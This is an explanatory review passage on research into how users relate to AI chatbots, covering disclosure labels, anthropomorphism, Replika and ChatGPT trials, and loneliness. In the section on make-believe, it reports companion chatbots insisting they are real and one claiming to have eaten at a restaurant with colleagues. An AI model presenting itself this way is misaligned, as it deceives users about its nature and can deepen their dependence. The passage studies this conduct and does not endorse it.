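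Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, the difference in closeness came from a sentence in the instructions, and a different sentence could have prevented it. A label effect is therefore evidence about users' expectations, which someone else can create, and not about their lasting dispositions.

The timing fits this explanation. Participants first rated closeness after three warm-up questions about things like their name and where they lived. Their ratings then rose by 1.21 points under the human label and 1.03 under the AI label. Together with the final averages, these gains imply that participants who thought they were talking to an AI already felt less close before the deep talk began, and that this early difference made up more than half of the final gap.

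They also wrote less, about 182 words compared with 198, and people who wrote more felt closer. Kleinert and colleagues take the shorter replies as a sign of lower motivation. That is plausible, but people may also have written less because they felt less close. The shorter replies can't have made the partner colder, because the partner's answers were already written.

People's dispositions may still influence how strongly a label affects them. Those who cared more about the welfare of others and of nature felt closer to partners labeled as human, but not to partners labeled as AI. This result was exploratory and only just reached significance.

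### Placebos and planted motives

Medical researchers have long had to account for patients who feel better after taking a sugar pill because they expect to. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, tested for a similar effect with word puzzles. They falsely told some participants that an AI was watching them through their webcam and adjusting the difficulty to suit them. People expected to do better with the AI, and in the second of two experiments they believed afterwards that they had, but their error rates did not change significantly.

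Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, then tried to lower expectations. They told some participants that a non-existent AI had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. These participants still expected the AI to help them, as did those told that it improved performance. A model of their decisions in a letter-recognition task also suggested that people took in information faster when they thought the AI was on. Expectations may therefore affect more than questionnaire answers, although the study had only 64 participants.

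In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues told each of 310 people that a mental health chatbot was caring, manipulative or without motives, and then had them talk to it for about half an hour. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88 per cent of those told it was caring believed this, but only 44 per cent of those told it was manipulative did. Those told it was caring also rated its advice as more effective.

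Half of the participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half to a version of ELIZA. With GPT-3, people who thought the chatbot was caring wrote more positively, it replied more positively in turn, and the conversation grew warmer. Suspicion had the opposite effect. Scientific American reports that this feedback loop was absent with ELIZA, which follows fixed rules. Changing what a user believes about a modern chatbot can therefore change how it behaves. Someone who later read the transcript might attribute the chatbot's warmth entirely to its design.

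The researchers in this experiment assigned the descriptions at random, but some of their main comparisons group people by the motive they perceived. People who accept that a chatbot cares about them may be more trusting to begin with, so those comparisons mix the effect of the description with the users' dispositions.

Later experiments also suggest that descriptions can change how people see a chatbot. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants watched a short video that presented language models as companions, tools or machines, or watched no video. The companion video changed which mental capacities they attributed to the models, while the other two had little effect. People who saw the companion video also trusted the models' outputs less than people who saw the tool video did.

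In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) had 46 people read that a Replika character had a "deep mind and emotion" or that it had neither, before a 15-minute chat. The first description raised people's sense that they could bond with the character, but not their sense that it could inspire or improve them. This result needs repeating, because the sample was small and there were only weak signs that the descriptions had changed anyone's beliefs.

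In several of these experiments, participants accepted favourable descriptions more readily than unfavourable or deflating ones. If that holds generally, it is easier for a company to raise expectations by calling its product a companion than it is to lower them with a warning.

### Did disclosure make no difference?

Some recent work seems to contradict Kleinert and colleagues. UX Magazine argued in 2026 that telling people they are talking to an AI "does much less work than we've been assuming", based on a study by Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026). *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* reports three experiments with about 100 people each. In the first, people talked to two versions of GPT-4, one that wrote like an anxious person and one that did not. Participants generally preferred the calmer version, but more anxious people felt closer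 to the anxious one than other participants did. People also wrote more negative messages to the anxious version, especially if they were anxious themselves.

These experiments can't show whether disclosure matters, because Castiello and colleagues told everyone that the partner was an AI. Participants may have liked both versions less than they would have liked a partner they believed was human. In the first two experiments, the researchers also told participants that the aim was to find out whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person, which invited them to ignore the label.

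The first experiment does suggest that persona and disposition work in combination, an effect the Oxford and AISI trial looked for and did not find. In the third experiment, 64 per cent of people felt closer to a chatbot with their own personality than to one with the opposite personality. This result is harder to interpret because the matching chatbot was also more positive on average. Agreeable people, whose opposite is a disagreeable chatbot, showed the preference most strongly, and some of them may have liked the matching chatbot because it was nicer.

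In *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot*, Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026) showed 307 people a dating match's answers to ten questions from the Fast Friends Procedure, and varied whether the match was labelled a human or an AI. ChatGPT had written every answer. The label had no significant effect on closeness or romantic interest.

This result is weaker than it looks because of who was excluded from the analysis. The preprint *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the researchers dropped 192 people who misidentified their match as human or AI. For some of these people, their reaction to the text may have overridden the label, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

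The researchers also adjusted for how much people liked the answers, which could hide an effect of the label. If an AI label makes an answer seem less sincere, people may like it less and therefore feel less close to its author. Comparing only people who liked the answers equally would miss this effect. The preprint gives some reason to suspect this problem. People rated the same answers as less natural and lifelike under the AI label, and among those with an AI match, people who found the answers more natural and lifelike liked them more.

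In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked participants to rate advice for a friend facing a possible breakup. They varied whether a person or GPT-4 wrote the advice and whether it was labelled as human or AI. In the first experiment (final sample of 641), GPT-4's advice scored higher for quality than human advice, whatever the label (4.02 against 3.58 out of 5). The label had no significant effect, but the researchers had set a strict threshold for significance, and both kinds of advice scored slightly lower when labelled as AI. Nearly a third of the original participants couldn't recall who they had been told wrote the advice.

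In the second experiment, with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added an icon. Researchers can't learn much about a label's effect from people who missed or forgot it. This time, advice with an AI label scored 3.60 for quality, and advice with a human label scored 3.91. Who actually wrote the advice still mattered more than the label.

### Different questions get different answers

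Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the researchers measured. In the second experiment by Festor and colleagues, GPT-4's advice was rated much higher than human advice for recognising the other person's emotions, and the label made no significant difference. Ratings of whether the writer seemed to share those emotions depended on the label rather than on who had actually written the advice. This makes sense because readers can judge from the words whether a writer has understood a problem, but whether the writer feels anything also depends on whether the writer is a human or an AI.

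Closeness probably draws on both judgements. It may also matter whether the reader is the person in need. Festor's participants judged advice meant for somebody else. Festor and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, by Yin and colleagues and by Rubin and colleagues, in which people received replies about their own emotional experiences. In both, an AI label lowered their ratings. Rubin's participants also showed this preference in their behaviour, as they were willing to wait much longer for a human reply instead of getting one from an AI immediately. None of these experiments directly compared personal and impersonal messages, so this explanation is still a guess.

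A label at the start may also work differently from reminders during the conversation. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people found chatbots less likeable, and trusted their competence less, when the chatbots mentioned being AI. Banks and Li worry that repeated reminders could take away support that some users value, but their small experiment did not test reminders.

All of these label and priming experiments measured responses within a single session. In the month-long Oxford and AISI trial, knowing that the partner was an AI did not prevent attachment, but it is unknown how much stronger the attachment would have been if participants had believed a person was writing back.

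## Which users see a person in the chatbot: a 21-day Replika trial

People given the same chatbot and the same description of it still differ in how much they see it as a person. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposed a theory of such differences before modern chatbots existed. According to the theory, people anthropomorphize a thing more when their knowledge of humans comes readily to mind and seems to fit it, when they want to understand and predict its behaviour, and when they lack connection with other people.

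Of these three factors, only the last is mainly about the user's own life, and developers can influence all three. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* separates humanlikeness, which designers build into a machine, from anthropomorphism, which is a conclusion the user draws. A humanlike voice or gesture makes that conclusion more likely by bringing people to mind. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of 35 studies, links each factor to a feature of the chatbot: a humanlike persona brings to mind what children know about people, help that adapts to the child engages the wish to understand, and supportive companionship appeals to the need for connection. Still, some people seem more inclined than others to see humanity in all sorts of things, and *Who Sees Human?* offers a measure of these stable differences.

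### Treating a computer socially without believing in it

People's social behaviour towards a machine is a poor guide to what they believe about it. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, had 56 students rank twelve objects by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, then discuss the ranking with a computer. The researchers told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that they would be evaluated only on their own work. The computer presented identical information to everyone, but students who expected to share its evaluation found that information friendlier and of higher quality, and moved their own rankings closer to the computer's. Telling students that they and the computer were the "blue team" had no significant effect.

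Nass and colleagues concluded that people can behave "as if" computers deserved human treatment while knowing that they do not. Proponents of this idea, known as Computers Are Social Actors, thought that the social response was automatic and universal, whereas anthropomorphism required a conscious belief.

The claim about everybody now looks doubtful. In a 1994 experiment, people rated a computer tutor more favourably when they gave their ratings on the tutor's own computer than when they gave them on an identical machine next door (5.6 against 4.5). That comparison involved 20 people. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 and found an average of 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar suspects that people respond this way only to technology that is new to them, but notes that participants may have assumed the two machines shared data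 and been polite to both. The tutor also avoided the word "I" and any mention of emotions, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots that use "I" and talk about emotions.

### Ten minutes a day with Replika or a crossword

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked people directly whether they saw a mind in the chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games (the New York Times' Mini Crossword, Wordle and Connections) for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 finished, 78 in the Replika group and 77 in the games group. Unlike the Oxford and AISI trial, this one had a comparison group that did a daily paid task without a chatbot.

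On average, Replika made no significant difference to loneliness or to social health, a questionnaire measure of how satisfied people were with their relationships and sense of belonging. Replika users also did not report significantly more impact on their relationships than people who had spent three weeks doing crosswords. These results rule out only fairly large effects. A trial with groups of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations and will usually miss much smaller ones.

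The groups did differ in their desire to connect. The researchers measured this by asking how much people wanted company, support and someone to talk to "right now", on a scale from 1 to 5. After a week, the Replika group averaged 1.95 and the games group 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks, but there was no significant gap on the first or last day. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a rise in the desire to connect with other people. But the questions did not specify people, and the gap could also mean that the games made participants want company less. Either way, the daily task seems to have affected a need that the researchers treat as something users bring. Only the scores from the first day, before participants knew their task, clearly measure a disposition.

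Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Only 14 of the Replika users had kept using it after the trial, and 6 still were. Of the word-game players, 40 had kept playing and 26 still were. This is good evidence that three weeks of assigned use does not give most people a Replika habit. It is weaker evidence about attachment or addiction, since someone can play Wordle every morning without feeling any bond with it. The averages also come from people who were paid to try Replika, so they don't describe people who go looking for a companion.

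### From wanting company to reporting an effect

Loneliness on the first day had almost no correlation with later anthropomorphism (0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), although the researchers had predicted that lonelier people would anthropomorphize Replika more. The correlation for the desire to connect was 0.40. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that lonely people do not always want to approach others, since chronically lonely people may distrust others and withdraw. On this reading, the three-factor theory is right about social need, but only when people with that need want to connect with others.

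Among people who played word games, the correlation between the desire to connect and anthropomorphism was only 0.07. Some of them did credit the games with a degree of mind, perhaps as they would an opponent. A gap as large as that between 0.40 and 0.07 would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time in groups of this size. This comparison deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because participants were randomly assigned to Replika or the games. It suggests that seeing a person in a product takes both a desire to connect and a product that offers something that could pass for company. But scores for the word games may have bunched near the bottom of the scale, leaving little variation for any trait to predict.

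The paper's main claim is that the desire to connect leads people to anthropomorphize the chatbot, which in turn leads the chatbot to affect their relationships. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how harmful or helpful their daily task had been for their social interactions and for their relationships with family and friends. The researchers measured impact as the distance from the neutral 4, so a 2 and a 6 both scored 2. In practice, people who anthropomorphized Replika to a greater degree tended to report that it had helped.

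Mediation analysis splits the association between two variables into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that does not. People who scored one point higher in the desire to connect scored 0.54 points higher in anthropomorphism, and each point of anthropomorphism was associated with 0.30 points more reported impact. The product of these two figures, 0.16, is the part of the association that runs through anthropomorphism. The remaining 0.13 could be due to chance. Guingrich and Graziano estimate that about 57 per cent of the association runs through anthropomorphism, but the margin of error on the 0.16 runs from 0.03 to 0.33.

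This result is much weaker evidence of cause and effect than the comparison between Replika and the games, even though both come from a randomised trial. The researchers randomly assigned the daily task, but not how much people wanted company or how human they found the chatbot. Someone enthusiastic about AI may both see a mind in Replika and credit it with helping, without either opinion causing the other. People could also have come to see Replika as a kind of person because it had helped them. The same surveys measured anthropomorphism and impact, so their timing can't show which came first.

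Among people who played the word games, each additional point of anthropomorphism was associated with 0.31 points more reported impact, almost the same as with Replika. Some people probably rate their task generously on every question, since seeing a mind in a crossword is unlikely to have changed anyone's family life. The same tendency probably explains part of the Replika result.

The outcome measure is also a problem because participants had to judge how much the chatbot had helped their relationships, and they could not observe how those relationships would have gone without it. Anthropomorphism was not significantly associated with scores on the broader social health questionnaire, which did not require that judgement.

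Guingrich and Graziano also divided the Replika users into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47, based on their mental health, social health, loneliness, self-esteem and neuroticism. The two groups reported similar impact. This is some evidence against the simple view that distress makes people susceptible, though a considerable difference could go undetected in groups this small.

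### How well traits predict anthropomorphism

The researchers then asked which of 29 characteristics measured on the first day best predicted how much each Replika user would anthropomorphize the chatbot. Their two methods gave very different answers.

In stepwise regression, a program adds and removes predictors one at a time for as long as this improves a score that rewards fit and charges a fixed penalty for each predictor. It ended with 20 predictors, which explained 75 per cent of the variance in anthropomorphism. LASSO regression is more cautious. It chooses the coefficients *b* that minimise

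(sum of squared prediction errors) + *k* × (|*b*₁| + |*b*₂| + … + |*b*₂₉|)

so that every predictor has to earn its place, and weak ones shrink to exactly zero. To choose the penalty *k*, the program repeatedly fits the model to nine-tenths of the people and tests it on the rest. This method kept six predictors and explained about 35 per cent of the variance.

The 75 per cent figure probably reflects overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in one sample that would not recur in another. The model has fewer than four people for each predictor. Even 20 columns of random numbers would explain about 26 per cent of the variance among 78 people. The published figure is corrected for the number of predictors in the final model, but not for the program's search through 29 candidates for the ones that happened to fit. The LASSO model started with the same candidates and dropped most of them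 because they did not improve the fit enough to justify the penalty.

Some of the stepwise coefficients also look like chance results. People who preferred to describe their own sexual orientation were estimated to score 2.27 points lower on a seven-point scale, but that estimate must rest on a handful of participants. People with better social health anthropomorphized more, but so did people with lower self-esteem and poorer social competence. Each of these findings might be true, but a model with so many predictors and so few participants is poorly suited to testing them.

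Five of the six LASSO predictors were opinions about whether AI has agency, whether it is conscious, and how good or bad it is for the person and for society. The sixth was the desire to connect. Guingrich and Graziano emphasise that both models kept this predictor, but its coefficient was only 0.03 in LASSO, the better model, compared with 0.42 in the stepwise model. The Oxford and AISI trial also found that attitudes were important, but the result here is partly circular, since someone who thinks on the first day that AI is conscious will tend to say later that Replika is.

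Neither percentage measures the user's share of the cause, because all 78 people used Replika. As Lewontin's argument implies, its design could not explain differences between them, however strongly it affected them. The unexplained 65 per cent includes measurement error, events during those three weeks and traits that nobody measured, so it doesn't measure the chatbot's share either.

### The chatbot's manner and the user's circumstances

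Researchers can estimate the effect of a chatbot's design only by varying it. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* with 115 people, mostly students, and a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. Half of the participants talked to versions that differed in warmth and competence. The others talked to versions that differed in cognitive empathy (working out what the user feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling). Each quality had three levels, and each participant talked to all nine combinations of their two qualities. Because each participant rated all nine versions, differences in ratings between those versions cannot come from differences between people.

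Raising warmth from the lowest level to the highest made the chatbot seem 1.31 points more human on a seven-point scale, with most of the increase occurring by the middle level. Affective empathy added 0.49 points and cognitive empathy 0.37. Competence greatly increased trust but had no significant effect on humanlikeness. A user who sees a person in a warm chatbot is therefore responding at least partly to the warmth. The study design probably exaggerates the effect, since people who meet nine versions in a row notice contrasts that users of one product don't see. Rating a chatbot as humanlike is also different from believing it has feelings, although in the Oxford and AISI trial a month with a warm persona affected that belief too.

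These results make the trait correlations in the Replika trial harder to interpret. Replika's replies depended on what each person wrote, so its behaviour differed somewhat between participants. Someone who wanted company may have written more intimately and received warmer replies, which made Replika seem more human. If so, part of what looks like a direct effect of wanting company came through the chatbot's warmer replies.

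Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, build their account around this sort of feedback. They adapt a theory by Urie Bronfenbrenner, a developmental psychologist who held that nobody can understand a person by studying the person alone. At the centre they put the user together with a chatbot that the user's own past messages have helped to shape, so that a person may be talking to a noticeably different chatbot at the 500th conversation than at the tenth. Around this pair they arrange circumstances:

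- the immediate setting, such as whether the person uses the chatbot privately or with others, and as a tool or a companion
- the links between settings, as when a habit from work carries over to home
- decisions by outsiders, such as prices, content rules and unannounced model updates
- the surrounding culture, including media coverage that primes trust or suspicion
- time, including how long the relationship has lasted and whether it has had ruptures

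Fabes and colleagues offer this as a framework for research and present no new data. It does not predict how much any layer matters, and almost any finding would fit somewhere in it. It is useful because it draws attention to causes that are neither lasting traits nor features of the chatbot's replies. The students in the desert exercise became more open to a computer's influence because of how someone else had arranged their evaluation. Participants in the Replika trial received payments and reminders, and being told not to share anything sensitive with the chatbot may have kept some of their conversations shallow. Even the trial's best social predictor partly reflected circumstance, because the questions asked whether people wanted company at that moment, so a person could score high after a bad week and low a month later.

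### Make-believe instead of projection

All of this assumes that people who describe a chatbot as humanlike mean it, but some philosophers think that users are knowingly playing a game. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot is a prop in make-believe and that its sentences have meaning only within the fiction. Roberts (2026), in *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds*, similarly argues that users often imagine they are talking to someone with thoughts and experiences. They imagine this mind much as readers imagine a character's in a novel, except that the chatbot answers them and they help write the story.

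According to Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, Roberts thinks this explains why people who feel affection for a chatbot have few qualms about wiping its memory or switching it off, and do not worry that it is bored while they are away. If he is right, these users feel real affection for the chatbot without projecting feelings onto it, just as a reader can cry over a novel without believing that somebody has died.

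The questionnaires in the Replika trial cannot rule out that participants who agreed Replika can feel love were talking about a character, just as a reader can agree that Sherlock Holmes is clever while knowing he is fictional. Researchers could learn more by asking people to answer once about the character and once about the software, or by watching what they do when believing in the character would leave them worse off.

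It is hard to argue, though, that every user is engaged in make-believe. Readers of fiction usually know where the story stops, but some companion apps make that less clear. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), many users reported that their companions had insisted on being real. One companion told its user, "My existence was not something you needed to believe in", and called its existence simply the truth. Another user asked her companion how it had known about a place she found while travelling, and it replied that it had eaten there on a business trip with colleagues. She may have been playing along, or she may have been asking sincerely. When a chatbot gives the same answer in both cases, a user who has begun to wonder whether it is a person has a harder time finding out that it isn't.

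Knowing that it is a game may not protect people either, because a user can treat the chatbot as a fictional friend and still act on its advice. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) accepts that the account helps explain how people use chatbots, but denies that it resolves concerns about dependency, exploitation and delusion. Roberts himself warns that a likeable character can persuade people of false things about the real world, because chatbots discuss the news and politics as well as their own invented lives.

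## Assigned use and chosen use: trials and panels of ChatGPT and Character.AI users

Participants in the Replika trial had to chat for at least ten minutes a day. Outside trials, people choose how long to talk to a chatbot, and how they feel may influence that choice. Statisticians call this self-selection. Heavy users may be lonelier than light users because lonely people talk to chatbots for longer, because long conversations take time away from friends, or both. Researchers call it reverse causation when they expected chatbot use to lead to loneliness but loneliness leads to chatbot use instead.

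Aalto University reports that in interviews with 18 active users of AI companions, users often said they had turned to a companion during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. The same project found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in Replika users' Reddit posts than in those of comparison groups. Such comparisons help only if the groups resemble the users in everything that matters, including grief that people didn't post about.

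### Nine versions of ChatGPT

The trial by Fang and colleagues, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, includes both assigned and chosen differences in how people used ChatGPT. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to have personal conversations, non-personal conversations or conversations on any subject they chose. This made nine groups of about 109 people. The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

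The researchers randomly assigned how participants talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about, but participants could use it for as long as they liked each day, provided they spent at least five minutes.

In the latest version of the paper, from October 2025, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of mode or conversation type on any of the four outcomes, although the conversations differed between the groups. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition.

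The first result is good evidence that none of these design choices had a large average effect within a month. With about 330 people per mode, the trial would usually have detected a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two modes, but it could have missed smaller ones. Because everyone used ChatGPT, comparing the groups cannot show the effect of features that all the versions shared. The same limit applies to the cold personas in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The second result is only an association, because nobody assigned people to heavy use.

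The first version of the paper, from March 2025, instead reported that voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion paper on the same trial by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), likewise linked voice to better well-being "when controlling for usage duration".

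Controlling for use is risky here because participants chose how much to use the chatbot after the researchers had assigned the mode. Imagine a trial in which neither text nor voice affects loneliness. Each group has 50 lonely people, who score 60 on a loneliness scale, and 50 others, who score 40. With text, only the lonely people become heavy users. Voice is more entertaining, so 25 of the others become heavy users too. Both groups average 50, but the heavy users average 60 with text and about 53 with voice. Voice seems to protect heavy users from loneliness only because more of the less lonely people became heavy users. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text avoids this mistake.

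### Why the heavy users did worse

Nolan (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier", but also quoted the researchers' more careful statement that higher daily use "correlated with" loneliness. Fang and colleagues had adjusted for each person's initial loneliness. This removes only part of the difference that self-selection creates, because a questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly.

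For example, suppose two people both score 50 for loneliness on the first day. One usually scores 45 but has had a bad week, and the other usually scores 55 but has had a good one. The second person talks to the chatbot more because they are usually lonelier. Four weeks later, both are back at their usual scores. The heavier user is now ten points lonelier than the other, even though they started with the same score and the chatbot had no effect on either of them.

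Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and nobody averaged as much as 28. A few extra minutes seem more likely to have been a sign of existing loneliness than to have done much harm to anyone's social life. That argument rests on plausibility, though, and because use was so low, the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

Fang and colleagues also looked at which people fared worst. In the first version, people more prone to emotional attachment ended up lonelier, and those who trusted the chatbot more depended on it more. The latest version links emotional dependence and problematic use to both trust and social attraction, which means finding the chatbot appealing as a possible friend. A general tendency to become attached is a disposition, but trust in one chatbot is harder to classify because it is partly a reaction to how that chatbot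 behaves. Trust may also result from dependence, since people have reason to think well of something they rely on.

Among heavy users, greater professional distance from the chatbot was associated with more dependence, which is odd if warmth is what makes people dependent. A reserved chatbot might leave people wanting more. Or dependence might cause the distance, if ChatGPT becomes more formal when a user declares love for it or keeps asking for reassurance. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to assign both the chatbot's distance and the amount of use, but this trial let participants choose how much they used the chatbot.

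### What OpenAI found in its logs

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary use of ChatGPT. They ran 25 classifiers, each a language model given a question to answer, over more than 3 million conversations, and no person read the conversations. One classifier checked for users expressing affection, and another for the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had ranked among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

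Most people's conversations were fairly neutral or practical, and a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. An average across all users, even in the trial, could therefore hide a large effect on a few. The logs don't show whether heavy use led these users to become emotionally involved or whether they used ChatGPT heavily because they wanted emotional involvement.

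Comparing voice and text shows how data on chosen use can mislead. In a separate sample of about 400,000 conversations, most of the emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, where researchers assigned text or voice at random, messages in text contained more of these signs than messages in voice. The gap in ordinary use probably reflects who chooses to speak aloud to ChatGPT and what they want to talk about.

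A survey of 4,076 users found only small differences between the two groups. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not. Answering was voluntary, and the survey appeared only on the ChatGPT website, while the voice mode was at first available only on phones, so respondents may not have been typical even of heavy users.

### Two weeks without AI

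Researchers can deal with self-selection more directly by assigning whether people use AI at all. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 people in the United States to stop using AI assistants. All of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day before the study. The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to stop for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

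The control group took a one-day break. Because all participants had agreed to give up AI and did so at least briefly, the groups' expectations were more alike than if one group had carried on as usual.

Productivity, rather than company, was the most frequent use for 84.4 per cent of participants, and a fifth said they had never used AI socially. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2 per cent of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected. The table gives the effect of the longer break in standard deviations.

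| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without AI |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 (could be chance) |

A fall of 0.10 standard deviations is small, enough to move someone of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or general psychological well-being.

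Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI assistants displace small exchanges between people. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe may ask a relative, and the conversation may move on to other things. In written answers, 7.7 per cent of the people who gave up AI for two weeks said they had turned to others for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. 18.8 per cent described seeking more contact in general, and 42.3 per cent noticed little or no change in their social lives.

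A mediation analysis fits this account. People who were socialising more after one week, and were more satisfied with it, tended to be less lonely at the end. The timing is better than in the Replika trial, which measured the mediator and the outcome in the same surveys. But here too the researchers did not assign the mediator, so people who became more sociable may have differed from the rest in other ways.

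The break reduced loneliness more among people who had had ChatGPT accounts for longer, which makes sense if people gradually come to use it as part of their daily routines. However, people who used ChatGPT for hours a day benefited no more than lighter users. If AI use causes loneliness by replacing human contact, the heaviest users should have benefited most. Turning to ChatGPT instead of a colleague, even for one question, may matter more than the minutes spent using it, but the trial did not test that.

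### How far to trust the deactivation result

Participants knew which group they were in. Someone who has just gone two weeks without AI may expect to feel more connected to other people and answer accordingly. Loneliness and social contact were self-reported, so this expectation could have affected both.

More people also dropped out of the group assigned to a one-day break, where 74.3 per cent completed the final survey, compared with 85.9 per cent of those assigned to two weeks. Money may explain this, since people received $80 for complying with the two-week break and $5.71 for complying with the one-day break. If different sorts of people left each group, the groups were no longer comparable.

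As a rough calculation, suppose the break had no effect and the one-day group lost an extra 12 per cent of its members, who would have stayed if they had been in the other group. Their absence would create a difference of 0.10 standard deviations in the final survey only if their loneliness had fallen by about 0.64 standard deviations more than average. That is possible but would be a striking coincidence. Zhao and colleagues also gave more weight to participants who resembled the dropouts and got a similar result.

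The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, and a much smaller effect that reaches statistical significance in such a trial tends to be overestimated. But about 19 per cent of those who finished in the two-week group had used AI when they were not supposed to, which would make the measured effect smaller than that of complete abstinence.

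The benefit at follow-up is harder to explain. Two weeks after the break, people who had given up AI for 14 days reported using it less than the others did, but the researchers found no significant difference in actual use among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records. The benefit may have lasted because people kept up the contacts they had made during the break, or because they continued to use AI less in ways the records did not capture. Dropout is also a greater concern here, since only 442 of the 625 people took part in the follow-up.

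The result doesn't conflict with the Replika trial, which was too small to detect an effect on loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations. Most of its participants also had no habit for Replika to displace. Taking AI away from established users is not the reverse of giving it to new ones, so researchers who want to know what happens to heavy users over time would have to run both kinds of trial.

### Access is not manipulation

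The deactivation trial measures the effect of having access to AI assistants. The two-week group lost the assistants' speed, knowledge, constant availability and manner all at once, so the trial can't show which of these mattered. A completely honest assistant with no personality could have had the same effect if it answered questions that people would otherwise have asked each other.

Manipulation requires something more, such as concealment, deception or pressure. Zhao and colleagues did not measure or vary any of these, and their explanation does not depend on them. People who ask an assistant for a recipe know what they are doing and get what they asked for. If they would otherwise have asked a relative, the lost conversation is a side effect. A developer could still be responsible for it, but removing flattery or false claims to have feelings would not necessarily prevent it.

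The trial doesn't measure attachment either. It probably left out some of the people most attached to ChatGPT, because anyone unwilling to give it up for $40 a week could not take part.

### Asking the same people again

Few people would agree to let a researcher decide whether they have an AI companion for a year. To study longer periods, researchers use panels, in which the same people answer the same questions several times. If *L* is a person's loneliness and *U* is their use of chatbots for company, a common way to analyse a panel is to estimate two equations:

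*L*(next survey) = *a* × *L*(now) + *b* × *U*(now) + everything else

*U*(next survey) = *c* × *U*(now) + *d* × *L*(now) + everything else

The number *b* measures whether people who use chatbots more become lonelier than others who were equally lonely at the start. The number *d* measures whether lonelier people increase their use more than others who started with the same level of use. Both can be above zero, in which case loneliness and use may each increase the other.

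Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia for a year. According to PsyPost, the surveys were four months apart, and 26 to 30 per cent of respondents to each survey reported using chatbots socially.

The results depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, greater social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness four months later, and more loneliness predicted greater use. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected used chatbots more later, but use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore more consistent than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

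The broader measure is also more stable, so the missing effect is less informative than it seems. If people's scores hardly change in four months, there is little change for chatbot use to predict. A single question picks up small changes more easily, but also passing moods. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls the idea that loneliness leads to chatbot use "very intuitive" and the reverse more surprising.

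Such a spiral is compatible with experiments in which chatbots help. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes work by De Freitas and colleagues in which AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with a person. Talking to a chatbot can make someone feel better that evening and still, if it becomes a habit, leave them with fewer friends a year later.

### What repeated surveys can rule out

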